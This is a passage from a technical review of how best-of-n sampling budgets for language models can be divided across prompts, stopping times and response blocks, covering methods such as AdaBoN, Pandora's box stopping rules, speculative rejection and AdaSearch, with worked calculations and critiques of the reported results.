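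By this measure, AdaBoN's lead is at most about five samples per prompt. The survival times also do not track the win rates. Qwen with ArmoRM has the lowest median win rate on AlpacaEval but the longest median survival time, 153. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same pair has a survival time of 152, although AdaBoN does not beat uniform allocation there.

Raman and colleagues may have drawn separate samples for the two allocations in their code, whatever the printed definition implies. In that case, uniform allocation would score only about 134 against itself if rewards follow bell curves, and AdaBoN's lead would be real. The published results point both ways:

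- The per-prompt comparison counts ties as wins, and AdaBoN never gives a prompt fewer than 90 samples. With shared draws, it would match or beat uniform allocation on at least 75% of prompts, because the best of 120 draws is among the first 90 that often. The reported 51% to 52% implies separate draws.
- The win rates of the standard-deviation rule vary very little from batch to batch. The middle half of the batches typically spans about 0.03, while 100 runs with separate draws would spread it over about 0.07 by chance alone. That suggests shared draws and many ties.

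The size of the saving depends on which reading is right. A typical median win rate on AlpacaEval is 0.58. To reach that win rate against a uniform allocation of 120 samples, another uniform allocation would need about 4% more samples if the draws are shared, and about 17% more if they are separate and rewards are bell-shaped. A saving near 20% is so far possible, but the survival times do not establish it.

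### Reallocating after every response

Zuo and Zhu treat the division of a budget as a *bandit problem*, a series of choices among options with unknown payoffs. Each prompt is one option. In every round, their basic algorithm draws and scores one new response to each remaining prompt. It drops a prompt once one of its responses reaches a set threshold, and uses the rest of the budget on the others. The threshold comes from expert judgement or from tuning on separate data.

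Their main result is a gain of 11.1 percentage points over uniform allocation in *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct response. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 competition mathematics problems, with an average of eight samples per problem. Users benefit from higher coverage only if something then picks out the correct response.

When a process reward model made that choice, accuracy improved much less. With an average of 16 samples, accuracy rose by 1.4 points for the same model and by 2.5 points for a 1-billion-parameter model, whose coverage rose by 10.7 points at that budget. A learned scorer may rank a wrong response above a correct one, as in ordinary best-of-n. It may also give a wrong response a passing score, after which the algorithm stops searching for a better one.

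The other results also need careful reading. On a set of 30 contest problems, accuracy rose by 3.33 points, which is one more problem solved. On programming questions, the gains reached 11.2 points, but the algorithm used the true labels to decide when to drop a question. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Zuo and Zhu used a newer Gemini model as the judge and measured a 3.4-point gain in accuracy, with average budgets of one to four responses. They count only the base model's responses in the budget, not the judge's computation.

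Because hard prompts tend to get longer responses, Zuo and Zhu repeated a test on programming questions with a fixed total number of tokens, and their algorithm still beat uniform allocation. They also tried drawing two, four or eight responses per prompt in each round, which reduces the number of rounds that must run in sequence. All three settings beat uniform allocation, though larger rounds had a smaller advantage at small budgets.

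In theory, full feedback beats a two-round method because it wastes no trial samples on easy prompts. Zuo and Zhu's experiments support this, but the two-round method they tested divides its second round in proportion to estimated difficulty. AdaBoN instead simulates the gain from each further sample, and the results for the standard-deviation rule show how much the second-round rule can matter.

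AdaBoN has not been compared with the trained predictor either. Raman and colleagues say they found no public implementation of the predictor, and that a comparison would have required training 216,000 networks, counting a separate one for every possible budget. But Damani and colleagues describe a single network that outputs the gains for all budgets at once, so 36 networks would be enough, one for each combination of the 12 model pairs and three prompt collections.

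### Agreement between answers as a signal

Both the trial stage of AdaBoN and the bandit algorithm need a scorer. Nguyen replaces the scorer with the agreement between two trial answers, in a system that chooses its final answer by majority vote. The method measures disagreement by the entropy H of the answers, scaled so that H is 0 if all the trial answers match and 1 if all of them differ. It then applies the greedy rule with an assumed success rate of p = exp(−H/τ), where τ is a tuning constant.

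With two trial answers, H can only be 0 or 1, so the remaining samples go equally to the questions where the answers differ. When the answers agree, p = 1 and the marginal gain is zero. If the model makes the same mistake twice on a question, that question gets no more samples, however large the budget.

A second answer still proved more informative than several signals that require only one answer or none. For the smallest of the five models, with an average of four samples per question, accuracy averaged over five benchmarks was as follows:

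| Basis for dividing the samples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 45.0% |
| Length of the question | 44.7% |
| The model's own verdict, "easy" or "hard" | 43.7% |
| Token probabilities of one trial answer, four versions | 44.4% to 45.0% |
| Agreement between two trial answers | 47.0% |

Nguyen found that dividing the budget according to question length, the model's own judgment or token probabilities, all plausible measures of difficulty, did no better than an equal split. These results do not rule out predicting difficulty from the prompt, because Nguyen did not test a trained predictor like that of Damani and colleagues.

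Sharing a budget also had no clear benefit over deciding separately for each question when to stop. Adaptive-Consistency, an earlier method that decides separately, did slightly worse than Nguyen's shared-budget method on the three smaller models and slightly better on the two larger ones, where it averaged 66.4% against 66.2% and 73.5% against 73.1%. The shared-budget method meets its total exactly, whereas Nguyen had to tune Adaptive-Consistency's stopping threshold for each model and benchmark to make it use the intended number of samples.

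Nguyen also explains why the gains fade as the budget grows. The greedy rule treats one correct answer as enough, but in a majority vote the correct answer must receive the most votes. With only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, extra votes reduce accuracy whenever the success rate is below one half. A larger budget moves more samples to hard questions, where the rule still predicts gains that majority voting does not produce.

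### Calibrating the scores that set the budget

A process reward model could supply the success rate directly, since its score is meant to predict whether the base model will reach a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* uses a predicted success rate p to set the number of samples at log(1 − C)/log(1 − p), rounded up and limited to a maximum, where C is the target probability of getting at least one correct response.

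The formula is very sensitive to overconfident scores. If the score is 0.9 and the target is 99%, it allocates two samples. If the true success rate is 0.2, two samples contain a correct response only 36% of the time, and reaching the target would take 21 samples.

In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) found that this problem made the allocation almost useless. They tested six base models on mathematics problems, with a strong open process reward model and a maximum of 64 samples. The reward model's uncorrected scores were too high and fell in a narrow range, so raising the target from 50% to 99.9% barely changed the average budget, and accuracy stayed flat. At a score of 0.9, for example, the formula assigns one sample at the lowest target and only three at the highest.

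To correct the scores, Ma and colleagues had the base models finish partial solutions several times each and recorded how often they succeeded. They then trained a network to map the reward model's internal state to a distribution of plausible success rates. The allocation rule averages the chance of success over that distribution, so uncertainty raises the budget. For a 90% chance of success, a prompt whose success rate is known to be 0.5 needs four samples. A prompt whose rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 has the same average rate but needs 16.

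With the corrected scores, the budget varied widely, and accuracy rose as the budget grew. On the easier problem set, the two strongest base models nearly reached their best accuracy with about a tenth of the maximum budget.

The correction generalized only partly to new problems. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.19 to 0.03 on the easier problems, some of which were used for training. On harder contest problems that the correction network had never seen, the gap fell from 0.77 to 0.42. With an error that large, the formula still sets budgets far from those it would set with accurate success rates.

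The formula also gives nearly hopeless prompts the maximum of 64 samples, because the number needed to reach the target grows without limit as p approaches zero. The greedy rule would give them almost none. Even with accurate success rates, the formula can therefore waste samples on problems that the base model cannot solve.

Ma and colleagues mainly compare the corrected scores with the uncorrected ones. Their main results include no curve for an equal split with the same average budget, although accuracy normally rises with the number of samples under uniform allocation too. The experiment shows that calibration gives the allocator a usable signal, but not how much accuracy the unequal budgets add.

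## When to stop sampling, and which unfinished drafts to drop

When a system handles one prompt at a time, it can't reallocate samples saved on that prompt to another. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) points out that AdaBoN then always spends its whole budget and takes two rounds, while best-of-n gets the same result in one. A system can still save compute on a single prompt by stopping once it has a good enough response, or by dropping weak drafts before the base model finishes them.

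### The Pandora's box problem

The economist Martin Weitzman studied the stopping decision in the late 1970s as the *Pandora's box problem*. A searcher pays to open each of several boxes containing random rewards, and can stop at any time and keep the best reward found. For a language model, each box is another response to the same prompt, so all the boxes have the same reward distribution and the same cost c, measured in units of reward.

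If the searcher knows the distribution, the best rule is to stop as soon as the best score reaches a threshold t, which solves

E[(X − t)₊] = c,

where X is the score of a new response. While the best score is below t, one more sample raises it by more than c on average, so the sample is worth its cost. Once the best score reaches t, the next sample gains c at most, and later samples gain no more than that. The threshold stays the same however many draws have failed, because they carry no information about the next one.

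Suppose scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the chance of a score above x is e⁻ˣ, and each sample carries a penalty of 0.05. The expected excess over t is then e⁻ᵗ, which equals 0.05 when t is about 3.0. One response in 20 passes this threshold, so the rule draws 20 samples on average. The response that passes exceeds the threshold by 1 on average, so the average final reward before penalties is 4.0. Always drawing 20 samples gives an average of only 3.6, and a fixed budget must be about 30 samples to reach 4.0.

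This saving of one third comes entirely from chance variation among draws for the same prompt. The rule stops early if a good draw comes early, and otherwise keeps sampling. Half of all searches end within 14 draws, while about one in ten takes more than 45.

How many draws the rule can save depends on how people value a higher score. In the exponential example, the rule saves about a third of the draws, even if each one takes much less compute. If the reward is a response's percentile among all the responses the base model could give, the rule saves about half. Stopping at the first response in the top 2% takes 50 draws on average and ends at an average percentile of 99, which best-of-n needs 99 draws to match. No stopping rule can do better on this scale, because the threshold rule is optimal.

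### Learning the threshold while sampling

In practice the system does not know the distribution. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate the threshold from the scores so far and add a safety margin to get an *upper confidence bound*, a value that the true threshold is unlikely to exceed. The system stops when its best score passes this bound. The margin starts wide, which guards against stopping too early on a misjudged distribution, and narrows as scores accumulate.

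For exponential rewards, they prove that the average loss compared with the known-distribution rule is at most a multiple of the mean reward, up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee is weak at ordinary budgets because the proof inflates the estimated mean by a margin of up to 50%, and the margin stays at that maximum for nearly 290 draws, whatever confidence level the user chooses. In the example above, a 50% margin raises the bound from 3.0 to about 5.1, a score that only about one in 160 draws reaches. The version they tested uses a simpler margin with an adjustable confidence setting.

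A cost of 0.05 also has no fixed meaning if scores for different prompts lie on different scales. Kalayci and colleagues therefore compare each score v with a benchmark κ, the 99th percentile of scores for the same prompt, and convert it to an *acceptance rate*:

min{1, 2eᵛ/(eᵛ + e^κ)}.

A response at or above the benchmark has a rate of 1, a response one point below has 0.54, and a response two points below has 0.24. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one response to the other. The rate depends only on the difference v − κ, so stretching the score scale still distorts it. Kalayci and colleagues interpret the rate as roughly the chance that a user would accept the response, but they did not test this interpretation with users.

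The system has to estimate both κ and the threshold. After a minimum number of samples, it takes the exponential of each score and fits an exponential distribution to the values above the median. This fit gives both estimates, which the system updates after every response. In a second version, the user sets a target acceptance rate, such as 0.9, instead of a cost.

The experiments used 100 prompts each from AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and two reward models. For each of the 1,600 combinations of prompt, base model and reward model, the researchers generated and scored 960 responses, then replayed them in 100 random orders. They set a target acceptance rate, recorded how many samples the stopping rule used, and found the fixed number of samples that reached the same average rate on the same prompt.

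For targets of 0.75 and above, the stopping rule needed 15% to 35% fewer samples than a fixed budget set separately for each prompt. Because the budget is set per prompt, none of this saving comes from differences in difficulty between prompts. The fuller results in the appendix show a saving of about 10% for a target of 0.70 and about 30% for targets of 0.90 and above. The saving falls again for targets close to 1, where the search often runs through all the stored responses. However, the comparison measures quality with the same reward model that guided the search.

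In a second test, both methods had the same average number of samples for each prompt, and the stopping rule found the higher score in a little over 54% of comparisons at most cost settings. For comparison, a rule with any constant threshold would win about 61% against a fixed budget equal to its own average, whatever the reward distribution. This figure is not in the paper. It follows from replaying the same orderings for both methods:

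- In 37% of cases, no response within the fixed budget passes the threshold, so the stopping rule continues and finds a better one.
- In 15%, it stops too soon and misses a better response within the fixed budget.
- In the rest, both methods return the same response, which counts as half a win.

The gap between 54% and 61% gives a rough idea of how much the rule loses by having to learn its threshold.

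*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes a Bayesian approach to the same problem, assuming that a prompt's scores follow a bell curve with unknown mean and spread. After three initial responses, the system updates its estimates with each new score and uses a precomputed table to check whether another sample is worth the extra compute. An extremely low score would inflate the estimated spread and encourage needless sampling, so the system replaces such scores with the current mean.

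BEACON's reported savings are much larger than those of Kalayci and colleagues, but the comparison is less strict. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, BEACON averaged 54.0% on three sets of mathematics problems with 6.5 samples per problem, against 55.2% for best-of-32. On general instructions, its win rate was 33.5% with 7.8 samples, against 36.0%. It therefore used 75% to 80% fewer samples, at slightly lower quality. Because extra samples bring diminishing gains, a fixed budget of seven or eight would also have kept much of the benefit of 32. The main results include no best-of-n baseline of that size, so they do not show how much the stopping rule contributed.

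### Stopping when responses arrive in batches

Both methods normally generate one response at a time, so they lose the speed of parallel sampling. Jacobson and colleagues argue that doubling the waiting time to halve the compute is rarely worthwhile for a system that serves users directly.

*Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed cost for every batch, which can represent waiting time, to the cost of each box. The searcher sees all the rewards in a batch at once. When the searcher can draw from the same distribution repeatedly, as with a language model, the optimal rule still uses thresholds. Each possible batch has its own threshold, which is the reward already in hand at which the expected improvement from running the batch equals its total cost. The searcher repeats the batch with the highest threshold until a reward passes that threshold.

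Applying this rule to the earlier example shows how quickly waiting costs reduce the benefit of stopping. Each sample still costs 0.05, and the table adds a cost for each round. Net reward is the final score minus all costs, and under the optimal rule it equals the threshold.

| Cost per round | Best batch size | Average rounds | Net reward, best batches | Net reward, one at a time | Net reward, one fixed batch of 20 |
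|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 1.9 | 2.66 | 1.90 | 2.50 |
| 0.50 | 17 | 1.1 | 2.13 | 0.60 | 2.10 |

If a round takes as much effort as two samples, sampling one at a time does worse than ordinary best-of-n, while sampling in batches of ten does better by 0.16. If a round takes as much effort as ten samples, even the optimal rule beats a single batch by only 0.03.

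The problem becomes much harder when a batch can combine several models with different costs and reward distributions. Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues give an example in which opening a box corresponds to sampling a draft. Each batch has a fixed cost of 10, plus 1 per box. One box contains 100 with a probability of 10%, and another always contains 9. Neither is worth opening alone, but together they yield 18.1 on average for a cost of 12. With many kinds of box and no limit on batch size, even determining whether any profitable batch exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. With a single model, it is easy to find the best batch size by trying each one.

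Jacobson and colleagues limit the search to two batches and use the measured waiting time of the first to decide on the second. A slow first batch usually means that the server is busy or the responses are long, so a second batch would probably be slow too. The system therefore requires a larger expected improvement before it continues. It measures quality by percentile. If the best response so far is at percentile u (written as a fraction), m more responses raise it by an average of

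(1 − u) − (1 − uᵐ⁺¹)/(m + 1).

Ten more responses raise the best response's percentile by 3.8 points on average when the best so far is at the 90th percentile, but by only 0.2 points when it is at the 98th. The system cannot observe this percentile directly, so it predicts it from the first batch's scores, using a statistical model fitted to other prompts.

In simulations, this rule matched the reward of best-of-n with a lower combined penalty for samples and waiting time. Using the measured delay helped most when delays varied widely and the first batch's delay predicted the second's. The simulations used the exact expected delay of a second batch, which a real system would have to estimate from server logs.

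Percentiles put all prompts on one scale, but they do not measure how much better one response is than another. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile counts the same whether the two responses are nearly identical or one is correct and the other wrong. A system that maximises percentiles may therefore draw a second batch for a prompt on which every response is already good enough.

### When a cheap score guides a costly check

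In some tasks, the system can check whether a response is correct, for example by running a program against tests. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies the case where this check takes far more resources than generating and scoring a response. The search continues until a response passes, and the aim is to minimize the total resources used.

If the relation between scores and correctness were known, the system would check a response only when its probability of passing exceeded a threshold τ. Suppose generating and scoring a response takes 1 unit of effort and checking it takes 10. One response in ten gets a high score, and half of these are correct, while only 1% of the others are. The optimal threshold is then 0.25, so the system checks only high-scoring responses. Each response takes 2 units on average, including any check, and has a 5% chance of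 ending the search, so the expected total is 40 units. Checking every response would take about 186.

For the realistic case, where the relationship is unknown, they propose ADAP, which works in rounds with growing budgets. Each round generates new responses, adds them to those not yet checked, ranks the whole pool by score, and checks the highest-ranked ones until one passes or the round's allowance runs out. Because ADAP uses only the ranking, it isn't harmed by scores that are uniformly too high, as the budget formula that Ma and colleagues tested is. But it requires that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing.

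Under that condition, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the optimal rule. This bound holds for every prompt, but it is too loose to predict a saving. In the example, the bound is 6,160, far more than the cost of checking everything.

In the experiments, the researchers counted each check as ten times the effort of a response and stored 512 responses to each contest mathematics problem. To solve every problem, the best fixed policy, which uses the same numbers of responses and checks each time, needed 2.9 times as much effort as ADAP in mathematics and 5.5 times as much in programming. As in Zuo and Zhu's bound, the requirement to solve every problem puts the fixed policy at a disadvantage. With the same average effort as ADAP, the best fixed policy still solved only 74.4% of mathematics trials and 88.0% of programming trials.

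These results cover only problems with at least one correct response in the stored set, which excludes 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. ADAP has no rule for abandoning a problem, so it would continue indefinitely on one of these. The scores also narrowed the search less than the example suggests. ADAP generated an average of 274 responses per mathematics problem and checked 155 of them, whereas the most efficient successful choice in hindsight would have needed 141 responses and 46 checks.

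The check removes one risk of best-of-n. A misleadingly high score can waste a check, but the system returns only responses that pass. Most open-ended requests have no such check.

### Dropping drafts part-way

Stopping rules avoid generating some responses altogether but require extra rounds of sampling. A system can instead start many drafts in parallel and save tokens by dropping the weakest before they are complete. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early version that uses memory best-of-n leaves idle. Best-of-n must leave room for every response to reach its full length, so most of the memory is unused while the responses are short.

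*Speculative rejection* starts with far more drafts than memory could hold at full length. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished drafts, and the system drops a fixed share with the lowest scores. The remaining drafts continue until memory fills again. The system returns the highest-scoring complete response.

If the system drops half the drafts each round, the rest can double in length before the next. Suppose one processor has room for 120 responses of 2,048 tokens. It can start 3,840 drafts, cut them to 1,920 after 64 tokens, to 960 after 128, and so on until 120 reach full length. This generates about 860,000 tokens, compared with 246,000 for ordinary best-of-120 on the same processor and 7.9 million for completing all 3,840 drafts.

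Sun and colleagues tested their method on 100 AlpacaFarm prompts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method running on one processor reached a reward that best-of-n would have needed 16 to 32 processors to match at similar speed. Some of this difference may come from the software, because they wrote an efficient program for their method but used a standard library function for best-of-n. The gain was smaller for an instruction-tuned version of the model, whose shorter responses left fewer opportunities to drop drafts.

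GPT-4-Turbo also compared each method's responses with those from best-of-120, in a test that used a different reward model for the search. Averaged over three base models, speculative rejection won 66.2% of these comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 62.9%. Speculative rejection approximates best-of-n, so it should not clearly beat it, but for one base model the gap was 14 points. Sun and colleagues report no error bars, but with 100 prompts each win rate could have a standard error of up to 5 points, so chance may explain some of the difference.

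Dropping unfinished drafts depends on early scores predicting final ones. Reward models are normally trained on complete responses, but Sun and colleagues found a substantial correlation between partial and final scores. In one example with 1,000 responses, dropping every draft that scored lower at 256 tokens than the eventual winner did would have saved 85.5% of the tokens. That cutoff isn't known in advance, so a real system must drop a fixed share of drafts and risk dropping the eventual winner.

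With many drafts, even a moderate correlation between partial and final scores can be enough to keep the best draft through a cut. If both scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 drafts has about a 97% chance of surviving a cut that removes the lower half. At a correlation of 0.3, the chance is about 85%, and repeated cuts would lower it further. The best of only 16 drafts stands out less, and at a correlation of 0.5 it has about a 60% chance of surviving a cut that removes three-quarters of them. If it is cut, another good draft may take its place.

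Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, trained the language model itself to make this prediction. They append the question "Would you do better if you started over?" to a complete or unfinished response and read the probability the model assigns to "No". For the training data, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote pairs of responses to real user prompts, and a reward model labeled each pair as a win, a loss or a tie. They cut some of the responses short so that the model learned to judge unfinished text. The system needs no separate reward model after training, but the training changes the base model's weights.

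The prediction can guide both when to stop sampling and which unfinished drafts to drop. To decide when to stop, the system draws responses in growing batches until one has a high enough probability of being as good as a fresh attempt. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy was 84.2% with one random sample and 91.0% with 16. The adaptive version reached 89.2% with an average of 1.2 samples, which is 74% of the improvement from using 16.

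However, the system wrote its first answer at temperature 0, always choosing the most likely next token instead of sampling at random, and this alone may improve accuracy in mathematics. It averaged 1.1 batches, so only around a tenth of the problems got a second attempt. Resampling would have had to correct about half of those to account for the whole gain. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the first answers alone. At a stricter setting, the system used 3.7 samples and reached 90.8%.

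Manvi and colleagues also tried stopping on the reward model's raw score, which worked little better than choosing at random which problems to resample. A raw score does not show whether the base model could do better on that prompt. The percentile and acceptance-rate methods address this by comparing a response with other responses to the same prompt.

In one experiment on dropping drafts, researchers started 16 responses to each general instruction and kept the best four after 128 tokens. The win rate against GPT-4 was 33.2%, compared with 33.8% when all 16 continued, and the average number of tokens fell from 7,259 to 3,220. Best-of-7 is a fairer comparison, because 3,220 tokens is enough for about seven complete responses. If the win rate rises in line with the expected maximum of draws from a normal distribution, best-of-7 would reach about 31%. By that estimate, dropping drafts raises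 the win rate by roughly two percentage points for the same number of tokens.

Sun and colleagues expected a larger saving if the share of drafts dropped on each prompt depended on how well early scores predict final ones for that prompt. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2025 method, ST-BoN, that uses no reward model and keeps the draft whose early internal states agree most with those of the others. They note that ST-BoN and speculative rejection could run inside their two-batch rule, which would then determine whether to start a second set of drafts.

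## Dividing a budget among the parts of one response

Blockwise search draws a new set of candidates at every block, so a system can also divide a budget within one response. It can follow a preset schedule that gives some blocks more candidates than others. It can also use the scores to choose which passages to redraw and which prefixes to continue.

### The AdaSearch schedules

AdaSearch, the method of Quamar and colleagues, is blockwise best-of-n that varies the number of candidates from block to block. In most of their experiments, a response has up to 128 tokens in four blocks of 32, and the search draws 120 candidate blocks in total. For mathematics, they doubled the response and block lengths because a 32-token block often cut a reasoning step in two.

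| Schedule | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Linear decay | 42 | 34 | 26 | 18 |
| Quadratic decay | 60 | 36 | 16 | 8 |
| Exponential decay | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |

Three growth schedules reverse the decay schedules, so exponential growth draws 8, 16, 32 and 64 candidates. All seven schedules are fixed across prompts.

The schedules use the same number of generated tokens and reward-model calls, but they differ in other resources. Under exponential decay, most of the texts to score are short. If the reward model reprocesses the whole response so far on each call, it processes 6,656 response tokens, compared with 9,600 under the uniform schedule. However, the search must hold 64 candidates in memory during the first block, or 2,048 tokens, which is almost twice the uniform schedule's peak.

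### Why the first block might deserve more

The argument for decay is that the opening of a response limits what can follow. If someone asks how to break into another person's computer and the first block starts listing methods, later blocks can hardly turn the answer into a refusal. Quamar and colleagues accept that this varies by task, since a story may depend on a late twist and a program on its final return statement.

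For 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, they also drew several candidates per block and calculated the variance of the reward scores within each block. The average variance fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second, and by over 75% by the fourth. When candidates score almost the same, an extra one has little chance of raising the best score by much.

A toy calculation, not in the paper, suggests how unequal the schedule should be. Suppose each block adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the final score. With n candidates, the expected gain from a block is its standard deviation times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The gain from one more candidate falls roughly as 1/n, so marginal gains are equal across blocks when each block's number of candidates is about proportional to its standard deviation.

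The reported drops in variance give standard deviations of about 1, 0.73 and 0.5 for the first, second and fourth blocks. Assuming 0.6 for the third, the rule allocates about 42, 31, 26 and 21 candidates to the four blocks. This is close to linear decay and much flatter than exponential decay.

The same model predicts that linear decay gives a total score 0.5% higher than uniform allocation, while exponential decay scores almost 3% lower and exponential growth 11% lower. Mild front-loading should therefore make almost no difference, but saving the budget for the end should lower the score substantially.

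Exponential decay can beat uniform allocation only if the blocks depend on one another, so that a better opening also improves the candidates that follow it. This is plausible for refusals, but the variance figures do not measure it. Part of the early variance may also be scoring error, since a reward model has little text to judge after 32 tokens. Extra candidates would then mainly give the search more chances to select one that is scored too highly.

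### The gain over best-of-n, in two steps

Quamar and colleagues tested eight language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 300 prompts from each of four datasets. HH-RLHF and HarmfulQA test whether responses avoid harm, IMDb asks for positive continuations of film reviews, and GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 compared each selected response with an ordinary response from the same model, with the order shuffled and ties forbidden. The paper reports how often the selected response won.

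The table averages those win rates over the eight models. The averages are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Dataset | Best-of-30 | Growth, mean of three | Uniform | Linear decay | Quadratic decay | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.5% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 76.5% | 77.9% |
| HarmfulQA | 79.1% | 83.3% | 86.3% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| IMDb | 80.8% | 80.2% | 84.7% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 87.2% |
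| GSM8K | 55.1% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 62.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% |

Selecting block by block, with the same budget for each block, gives most of the gain over best-of-n. This uniform search adds 3.8 to 7.7 points to the win rate of best-of-30. The three decay schedules add a further 1.2 to 1.6 points on average, and the paper uses this average for its main comparison. Exponential decay alone adds 1.8 to 5.1 points.

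In one of the paper's most striking results, Mistral-7B's win rate on GSM8K rises from 53.7% with best-of-30 to 77.2% with the average decay schedule. Uniform blockwise search already reaches 74.3%, so unequal allocation accounts for about three of the 23.5 points gained.

With 300 prompts, a win rate near 75% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a lead of one or two points for a single model is weak evidence that a schedule is better. The decay schedules lead uniform allocation by an average of 1.5 points across all 32 combinations of model and dataset. Exponential decay beats uniform allocation in 24 of the 32, ties in two and loses in six.

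The quadratic schedule offers a check on that lead. It differs from the exponential one only in moving four candidates from the first block to the second, so the two should perform almost identically. But exponential decay did better by 2.2 points on average, and by 11.7 points for Qwen on HarmfulQA. The quadratic schedule beat uniform allocation by only 0.8 points on average.

Four candidates cannot plausibly account for that difference, and sampling error alone is unlikely to produce such a consistent average. The exponential runs may have differed from the others in a way the paper does not describe. Until another group repeats the comparison, exponential decay's lead over uniform allocation is weak evidence for front-loading.

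The evidence against growth schedules is stronger. On average, they did worse than uniform allocation on every dataset, by 2.8 to 5.2 points. As in the toy calculation, giving the first block less than an equal share of the budget hurts performance more than giving it a larger share helps.

Some models were also exceptions to the general pattern. Uniform allocation had the highest win rate for Pythia and the DPO-trained Llama model on HarmfulQA and for Qwen on IMDb, and it tied for the highest for Mistral on IMDb. A growth schedule did best for the DPO-trained Llama on HH-RLHF and for DeepSeek and Pythia on GSM8K. These leads are mostly smaller than the sampling error.

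Averaged across schedules, decay gained 1.6 and 1.2 points on the two harmlessness datasets, compared with 1.4 on film reviews and 1.6 in mathematics. The harmlessness gains should have been larger than the others if a response's opening matters mainly because it determines whether the model refuses or complies.

### What the win rates measure

For harmlessness, GPT-4.1 was instructed to judge only how harmless each response was, so an unhelpful refusal can win. The same limitation applies to the paper's claim that small models with AdaSearch beat Llama-405B, which is over 50 times their size. Their win rates on HH-RLHF were 71% to 85%, but these don't measure how useful the responses were.

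For mathematics, GPT-4.1 preferred correct answers and, when both were correct, strongly preferred the longer and more detailed solution, so the GSM8K win rates don't measure accuracy alone. They are also hard to interpret for Llama-2-7B, DeepSeek and Pythia, because every schedule had a win rate below 50% with these models. The highest for Pythia was 23.7%.

Quamar and colleagues attribute these low figures to weak reasoning. But each model was compared with itself without search, so choosing candidates at random would give a win rate near 50%. Taken at face value, the figures mean that search made the responses worse. The process reward model scored steps that began with markers such as "Step 1", which some of the models did not write, so it may have had few steps to score.

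The proxy rewards are also weaker evidence for decay than the win rates are. With DeepSeek on HarmfulQA, the average reward was 0.21 for best-of-30, 0.20 for uniform blockwise search, 0.23 for decay and 0.22 for growth. On GSM8K, best-of-30 and decay both scored 0.31, so a higher average reward cannot explain why decay's win rate was 13 points higher.

Quamar and colleagues also varied the decay rate γ, the ratio of each block's candidate count to the previous block's. In a test with 50 prompts, values between 0.4 and 0.6 did best. With 120 candidates, a rate of 0.4 would give successive blocks roughly 74, 30, 12 and 5. Rates of 0.1 and 0.2 left too few candidates for later blocks, while 0.8 and 0.9 left too few for the opening. The poor result at 0.8 is surprising because that rate gives about 41, 33, 26 and 21 candidates, almost exactly the best allocation in the toy calculation.

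### AdaBeam: a schedule for the beam width

AdaBeam applies the same idea to beam search by changing the beam width from block to block. As before, each surviving prefix gets as many continuations as the next beam width. With widths of k₁ to k₄ and blocks of B tokens, the number of generated tokens is

B × (k₁ + k₁k₂ + k₂k₃ + k₃k₄).

Because consecutive widths multiply, doubling all of them roughly quadruples the budget, whereas doubling every number in an AdaSearch schedule only doubles it. The paper does not list the widths it used, but as an illustration, widths of 9, 6, 5 and 4 require 9 + 54 + 30 + 20 = 113 candidate blocks, close to the 114 for a constant width of six.

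Because selection starts only at the second block, a wider first block makes selection stricter there. In the example, 54 candidates compete for six places at the second block, compared with 36 under a constant width. At the last block, the search chooses the final response from 20 candidates instead of 36.

Quamar and colleagues tested AdaBeam on HH-RLHF with four models, again measuring win rates against ordinary responses.

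| Base model | Decay | Uniform | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.6% | 76.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 78.6% | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 86.4% | 83.2% | 77.7% |

Decay beat uniform allocation for all four models, by an average of 3.5 points, and uniform allocation beat growth by 3.7. These results are more consistent than those for AdaSearch, although they cover only one dataset and one reward model. The paper labels its uniform version "Tree-BON", after another group's method, but that method gets most of its advantage from a scorer that AdaBeam does not use.

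### TreeBoN: more continuations for promising prefixes

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses scores to choose which prefixes to extend. In the standard setting, the base model writes 128 openings, each a quarter of the maximum length. The search keeps the 32 with the highest scores and draws four continuations of each, making 128 candidates again. It repeats this for the third and fourth quarters and returns the best complete response.

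Every layer has the same number of candidates, so the budget is spread evenly over the length of the response. The feedback affects only how each layer's budget is divided among prefixes. Each prefix that passes the cut gets four candidates, and the rest get none. The total number of generated tokens is the same as for best-of-128.

The scorer is unusual. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. If the trained model finds a token more likely than the original model did, the training has favoured that token. TreeBoN adds up these differences over a prefix of K tokens:

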